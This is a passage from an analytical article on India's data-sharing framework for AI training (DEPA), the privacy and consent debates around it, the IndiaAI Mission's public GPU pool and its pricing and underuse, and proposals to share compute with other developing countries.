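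iSPIRT concedes that noise can make a model less accurate, and says that other techniques may suit some uses better. Its explanation of the privacy budget gives no maximum for epsilon, although the guarantee means little without one. At an epsilon of 10, the factor is about 22,000. A real attacker might learn far less than that, but the mathematics would no longer rule much out.

The noise also distorts results most for small groups. An error of 2 hardly matters in a count of 130, but it makes a count of 4 almost useless. People with rare diseases or from small communities therefore benefit least from a strictly private model, unless many institutions contribute data about them.

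Differential privacy also does not prevent harm to groups. If a credit model learns that people in one district tend to repay late, a reliable borrower there may pay more for a loan even if her own record was never in the data.

### "Regulation for AI"

DEPA for AI Training comes with a proposal for who should supervise it. In the third post of the Open House series, the iSPIRT volunteers Antara Vats, Vibhav Mithal and Sunu Engineer contrast "regulation for AI" with the "regulation of AI" they see in the United States and the European Union. Regulation of AI sets rules on what models may not be or do, with tests that depend on how risky the model is. They compare this to drug approval, where many companies with promising drugs give up before completing the required trials. Regulation for AI would set standards and help companies meet them cheaply, because the shared infrastructure would handle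 much of the compliance.

The comparison with drugs supports the volunteers' point about cost, but drug trials are expensive partly because many promising drugs turn out to be ineffective or harmful. A clean room can show that a company trained its model on permitted data, but not that the model gives good medical advice. To assess that, the volunteers propose simulating a model's effects on society before its release, though they say the methods are still at an early stage. They also borrow the European idea of risk categories, with proportionate penalties, so the two approaches are closer than the slogan implies.

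A self-regulatory organisation would run the system. It would register the data providers, model builders and clean room operators, and guide companies in releasing safe models. The volunteers say they have not fully worked out its functions. Its strongest power would probably be to cut off a model builder that breaks the rules from every hospital and bank in the system. It would have no such power over a company that doesn't need the data, and iSPIRT acknowledges that those outside the system can ignore its guardrails.

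This organisation would be another version of Sharma's neutral third party, and it would find it just as hard to stay independent of whoever pays for it. Self-regulation also works better when a public regulator can step in, and India has been slow to set one up. Parliament passed the data protection act in 2023, but the government issued the rules only in November 2025 (Storyboard18, 2025). The act assigns complaints to a Data Protection Board, but in August 2026 the board still existed only in law, according to *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026).

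### The 2026 handbook and its critics

In October 2026 India's IT ministry launched a handbook on DEPA for AI Training, which it developed with iSPIRT's support. According to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026), the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, presented it in Bengaluru and said the ministry would take the framework forward. Sood said the framework would also allow cross-border projects, and described DEPA as India's contribution to global science diplomacy.

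The handbook is still a draft for discussion, so the market Sharma expected within months has no final rules. Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026) mentions a potential value of $500 billion by 2030. That is more than a tenth of India's annual economic output, which is a lot to expect from a system that has barely started.

The handbook soon attracted criticism, and iSPIRT published an unsigned reply. The most serious dispute is about consent. Critics asked whether the handbook leaves out the people whose data it would open up. iSPIRT replied that consent gives permission but doesn't provide protection, and that relying on it alone can distort the data. It cited a Canadian stroke registry that required each patient's consent. Among patients who consented, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the others.

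These figures match those the registry's researchers published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004. Patients who are dying or cannot speak are much less likely to sign a consent form, so a model trained only on consenting patients would badly underestimate how deadly strokes are. But the researchers wanted to waive consent only for minimal-risk observational research. Their result is a weaker argument for letting banks train a commercial credit model without asking their customers. There are also options between individual consent and none, such as letting patients opt out.

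iSPIRT's reply says that consent should remain wherever the law requires it. Yet two of its volunteers, Hari Subramanian and Sarang Galada, had written earlier that clean rooms work by "eliminating the need for consent specifically for data sharing". The critics therefore have a point. A clean room controls who can see a patient's record, but she may still object to what the model is for.

iSPIRT is on firmer ground when it says that consent to training is hard to withdraw. A bank can stop sharing Rajani's statements, but nobody knows a cheap and reliable way to remove her influence from a trained model. With a small epsilon, the model would be much the same whether or not her record was ever in it, and she has less to withdraw.

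Critics also said the design is not new. They pointed to Findata, a Finnish agency that has given researchers access to health data since 2019, to the secure data environments of Britain's National Health Service, and to a brain tumour study involving Penn Medicine, an American hospital group. iSPIRT replies that Aadhaar did not invent biometrics and UPI did not invent QR codes. It says DEPA is new because it combines known parts into an open standard, so that any data provider can contract with any model builder. A single secure environment works for the NHS, which holds its data centrally, but not for a researcher who wants to combine private insurance claims, crop yields and weather data.

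The brain tumour study is iSPIRT's best evidence for this, because 71 institutions took part and, according to the reply, spent years negotiating separate legal agreements. iSPIRT's claim that the study "achieved 99% accuracy" looks like a mistake. The study, published in *Nature Communications* in 2022, used data from 6,314 patients. Its main result was that the shared model was 33% better than a model trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. The 99% probably comes from an earlier experiment with ten institutions, in which a model trained without pooling the data reached 99% of the quality of one trained on pooled data.

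The study shows that hospitals can train a useful model together, but they did so without DEPA. They used federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its data and shares only updates to the model. DEPA's advantage would be to replace years of negotiation with a standard contract. That is plausible, but iSPIRT has not yet shown it with a project of similar size.

The remaining objection is that institutions and model builders would gain from the data while the people it describes would not. iSPIRT points to the handbook's "data collaboratives", organisations that would pool people's data and bargain on their behalf. It argues that one person's record is worth almost nothing alone, but that a large group could negotiate with global AI companies for royalties, part-ownership of a model or priority access to treatments.

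The system allows such payments but does not require them. Subramanian and Galada expect most data collaboratives to be for-profit companies that collect money from model builders and distribute it to data providers. In their drug example, those providers are the drug companies, not the patients. iSPIRT says DPI should not impose a single business model, but without a rule on sharing, the institutions that hold the data will probably keep most of the money. The handbook's final version could set a minimum share for patients or public hospitals, which would provide the assurance against monopoly that Sharma asked for in 2023.

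### A bank, a fintech and two million questions

In the first production use that iSPIRT reports, a fintech company checks whether its customers already have accounts at a large commercial bank. It sends their encrypted details, such as phone and tax numbers, to a clean room that already contains the bank's customer list. The clean room returns only a yes or no, and the bank never sees the details. In its first two weeks, the system answered more than 2 million of these queries, 99% of them in less than a tenth of a second.

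This is good evidence that the clean room and the key service can handle a bank's normal traffic. But the task is to look up a customer in a list and involves no training, so it does not test whether a model stays accurate after the software adds noise, or whether rival institutions will agree to contribute their data.

For AI training, iSPIRT offers developers sample projects on COVID-19, brain tumour scans and credit risk. When it published them, it listed fine-tuning large language models (adapting an existing model with extra training) as a planned feature. It has not named any widely used model that a company or public body trained through DEPA.

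## Whether the model extends to compute, AI models and other countries

Sharma and his co-authors write in their iSPIRT post that capital and compute are "clearly not our strong points". Even if India's data attracts capital, India can buy chips only if they are available. In an earlier post in the same series, Vats, Mithal and Engineer write that AI "fireflies" across India will need compute infrastructure. They also want large foundation models that Indians build and run independently of the big technology companies. Neither post explains who would pay for the chips or how to share them out. India's government has tried to answer those questions with the IndiaAI Mission.

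### Sharing protocols and sharing chips

When Rajani joins UPI, the extra cost is close to zero, and everyone already on the network gains another person they can pay. But while a start-up is using a graphics processing unit (GPU), the usual chip for AI, nobody else can use it. Common standards still help, because a single application form and software interface make it easier to find a chip or change supplier. Every hour of use costs money, though, so cheap access needs a subsidy, and if demand exceeds supply, somebody has to decide who goes first.

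The government's G20 task force, under Kant and Nilekani, later described a "DPI approach" to AI. The approach consisted of open datasets, reusable toolkits and open models, according to the passage quoted in Chandola and Sarma's *Democratising AI* (2026). Anyone can copy these at almost no cost, unlike chips, which the passage does not mention.

### A public pool of private chips

Agrawal (2024) reported in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute* that the government had set aside 45.6 billion rupees for compute, or 44% of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of about 104 billion. In March 2026 the mission's compute pool contained 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026). Sharma and Munga (2026) explain in *South-South AI Collaboration* that private companies buy and run the hardware, while the government decides who may use it and at what price. (This Sharma is Lakshmee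 Sharma, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment.) The suppliers include Jio, Tata Communications and Yotta, a data-centre company.

The advertised price is 65 rupees per GPU-hour, about 70 US cents, but better chips cost more. Companies bid to supply each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets its price. The lowest bid for an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip common in AI training, was 153 rupees per hour on demand, according to veda.ng, an Indian website that analysed the mission's accounts. The usual 40% subsidy reduces this to about 92 rupees, the price given in Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.

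Start-ups that build foundation models can get a subsidy of up to 100%, but must give the state a small share of the company. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the stake in Sarvam, the best-known of these start-ups, may be 1-2%. This creates a conflict of interest that UPI does not have, because the government would own part of one applicant while choosing among its rivals.

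Of the first 190 approved projects, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small firms, and 27 to universities and researchers. Experts disagree about who should get priority. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm told Singh for *India's AI compute race* (2026) that a first-come-first-served system could favour institutions good at writing proposals. He would guarantee a basic allocation to researchers working on Indian languages and AI safety. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India would give the chips to "a few deserving players", because he thinks advanced models benefit from scale.

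Rationing matters less while many of the chips are idle. In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that a fifth of the available GPUs were in use, and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The underlying figures, which veda.ng takes from the Economic Times, are 33,099 GPUs committed by suppliers, 12,638 assigned to users and 7,418 in use. An official admitted in October that there was "not enough uptake", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government now plans to encourage suppliers to sell capacity abroad.

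Yet the same month, Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said he was waiting three to six months for GPUs. Investors quoted in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) also said access was a bigger problem than cost. The public pool probably suits such companies poorly. One consultant told Singh that leases ended after seven days, which is risky for a company adapting a model. Subbarao said many of the chips were better suited to running finished models than to training advanced ones, and that researchers could not yet rely on the service.

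The next bidding round is meant to solve part of this problem. The government would buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and pass it on to users. At the average bid in earlier rounds, 115 rupees per GPU-hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's whole compute budget. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, but the government would now bear the loss if the GPUs sat idle.

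### How far 38,000 chips go

The table compares India's GPU pool with some large uses of compute. A GPU running continuously provides 8,760 GPU-hours a year. The estimate for a leading company's fleet comes from Sunil Gupta, Yotta's chief executive, who said in Digital Watch's *India's AI Future Sovereign Infrastructure and Innovation at Scale* (2026) that a company like SpaceX or Meta can have a million GPUs.

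| Compute | Basis | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company's fleet, for a year | 1 million GPUs | 8.8 billion |
| India's public pool, for a year | 38,000 GPUs | 333 million |
| Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta's disclosure | 31 million |
| Sarvam's allocation | 4,096 H100s for six months | 18 million |
| Final training of DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | DeepSeek's disclosure | 2.8 million |

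India's pool might not be able to train a model like Llama 3.1 even once, although in theory it has enough compute to do so about ten times a year. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s in one closely connected cluster. India's first round of bidding brought in 12,896 H100s, divided among several companies. The pool's data centres are spread over six cities, and ordinary training methods need much faster links than those between cities. Llama 3.1 is also old by now, and the most advanced models since then have almost certainly needed more compute.

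The chips also differ. The lowest bid for an hour on an Intel Gaudi 2 was 57 rupees, less than half the roughly 140 rupees for an H100. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. A company with a million newer chips would therefore have more than 26 times the capacity of India's pool.

Gupta thinks India will need several million GPUs once AI services are as common as UPI. A. S. Rajgopal, who runs another cloud company, gave a lower estimate, 200,000, in Digital Watch's *Driving Indias AI Future Growth Innovation and Impact* (2026). Both men sell computing capacity, and Rajgopal said he did not see many start-ups using the public scheme. Their forecasts may prove right, but while existing chips sit idle, there is no good case for rushing to buy millions more.

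It is hard to say how much the pool has been used. In August the government told parliament that it had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is less than 3% of the pool's capacity for a year. The total probably leaves out much of the support for foundation models, because it is only about half of Sarvam's reported allocation. The 7,418 GPUs in use earlier in the year would supply 65 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly.

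### Can local data replace compute?

In answer to the shortage, two iSPIRT volunteers, Hari Subramanian and Gaurav Aggarwal, write that even small amounts of "contextual data" can drastically reduce the data and compute needed to reach the same performance. They mention "credible research" but do not name any.

Their claim is plausible for adapting an existing model, since somebody else has already paid for most of the training. In May 2025, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, an adaptation of a 24-billion-parameter model by the French company Mistral. Sarvam reported an average improvement of 20% over the original on Indian-language benchmarks. It also reported improvements of 21.6% on mathematics and 17.6% on programming, so much of the Indian-language gain may have come from better training in general.

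Sarvam has since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Their training is a harder test of the claim, and the compute figures do not support it. Sarvam was allocated more than six times the compute that DeepSeek reported for a much larger model. The comparison is partly unfair to Sarvam, because DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, while an allocation can cover failed runs and several models. Even so, Sarvam, India's best-known model builder, asked for thousands of advanced chips for half a year, so access to Indian data had not made large-scale compute unnecessary.

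The results on Indian tasks are promising but hard to judge. Gupta said that Sarvam's model was beating Gemini and ChatGPT on many benchmarks, including reading handwritten notes, but he gave no scores, and Yotta had supplied the GPUs for training the model. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* makes the narrower claim that Indian models outperform leading ones "in some cases" on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. That fits the idea that local data helps most with material foreign companies rarely see, such as Indian forms and scripts. It does not show that an Indian model reasons better in Tamil or gives better medical advice in Hindi.

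People who favour large general models argue that these models learn mathematics, programming and reasoning from text in many languages, and can then use most of those skills in Hindi. A smaller local model may handle more Hindi expressions but solve fewer problems. A specialised model's lead can also disappear when the next general model is released. Many Indian companies already act on this view. Kanishk Agrawal, the technology chief of Judge Group India, told Singh that his company adapts and runs existing models, and that building one from scratch is impractical for many start-ups.

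But scale does not help much with languages that have little digital text. Subbarao said that even 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if the collection of Indian-language text is thin. In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the price of computing will fall without India's help, but nobody else will collect data in India's languages. He would therefore spend less of the mission's money on chips. Juspay's queue is a partial counterargument, because falling prices do not help a company that cannot get a chip this quarter.

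The best use of Indian data is probably to improve the strongest open-weight model, which is only a few months behind the closed ones. This supports Sharma's emphasis on data. It also weakens the case for training Indian models from scratch, unless India expects foreign companies to stop publishing their weights. India would then need people who already know how to train a large model, because that expertise takes time to develop.

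### MOSIP abroad

Sharma's best example of public technology spreading to other countries is MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform. The International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore developed this free software so governments could build their own national identity systems. Sharma told France 24 that MOSIP was "in 26 countries" and that 943 million citizens had signed up to use it.

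A government can sign an agreement or run a small pilot long before it issues identity numbers to everyone. Sharma did not say how many of the 26 countries had reached each stage, so it is hard to tell from the total how far they have progressed.

The 943 million figure is very unlikely to be the number of people enrolled. The Philippines and Ethiopia, two of the largest countries to adopt MOSIP, together have about 250 million people. Even if all of them had enrolled, the other 24 countries would have had to enroll an average of 29 million people each, and Togo, one of those countries, has fewer than 10 million. Sharma may have been quoting the combined population of all the countries involved, which is how many people MOSIP might eventually reach.

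MOSIP is still good evidence that other countries can adopt Indian-made public technology. Sharma attributes its success to built-in privacy and to its being "not weaponizable". The second point is strong, because a government that runs its own copy can keep using it after a dispute with India. A country that rents Indian GPUs has much less security, because the supplier can switch them off.

### Maitri and the African shortage

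At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, an official working group proposed a platform for sharing AI resources between countries. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant, chaired the group and worked with Kenya and Egypt. The platform's name, Maitri, is Hindi for "friendship" and short for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. It would give researchers and innovators access to compute, data and open models. In Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), Garg describes the platform as voluntary, non-binding and modular, so each country could adopt the parts it wants.

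This is the government's proposal, not Sharma's, and it was still a concept when Garg presented it. He announced no budget, number of chips or starting date. A voluntary platform can work for datasets and models because a country loses little by letting others copy them, but for compute, some country has to give up chip-hours or pay for them.

The amounts need not be large. At the same session, the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year for training and research and has only 5% of that. The full need is about 285 GPUs running all year, less than 1% of India's pool. At the average bid price, supplying them would cost India about 290 million rupees a year, roughly 0.6% of the mission's five-year compute budget. India could meet the whole need with chips that are now idle.

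Gitau mentioned that Cassava, an African technology company, was installing 2,000 GPUs. At full use these would supply 17.5 million GPU-hours a year, seven times the need she described. Africa may need much more compute than she estimated with her index, or the main obstacle may be something other than a shortage of GPUs. Her experience supports the second explanation. She recalled development projects that bought computers and found three years later that nobody had ever switched them on. She wants governments to prepare skilled staff, datasets and useful applications before they spend money on a data centre.

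Shaun Seow, who heads a group of Asian philanthropies, objected that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make it impractical to share compute between India and Indonesia. Such delays could matter for a robot or a live conversation, but hardly for a training job that lasts a week. The legal obstacle he raised is more serious. Many countries require companies to process certain data within their borders, so a Kenyan hospital might be unable to send its records to Mumbai even if it could use the chips there for free.

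Sharma and Munga see good reasons for developing countries to cooperate. These countries often have similar problems, and together they can share the costs and bargain for better prices. South Africa's national computing centre already serves researchers in neighbouring countries. In Latin America, more than 30 institutions have contributed to LatAm-GPT, a regional language model. The institutions decide how others may use their data and usually keep ownership of it.

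Sharma and Munga warn that sharing between developing countries can reproduce the dependence it is supposed to reduce when governments join without money of their own. They also doubt that smaller countries could copy India's compute scheme, which relies on a large budget, many engineers and bargaining power with suppliers. Past projects between developing countries had mixed results. Brazilian farming methods raised yields in parts of Africa but sometimes damaged the soil, until local farmers and researchers adapted them. India's network for teaching and medicine in Africa suffered from delays and top-down management.

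India also depends on other countries for its chips. In Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, the government acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", without naming it. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of those in India's pool. American export rules can therefore restrict what India buys, and perhaps whom it may serve. A Kenyan start-up on an Indian platform would need both the Indian and American governments to keep allowing it access. It might accept that risk if the alternative is an American cloud at several times the price, but it would be safer with several suppliers and a model it could move between them.
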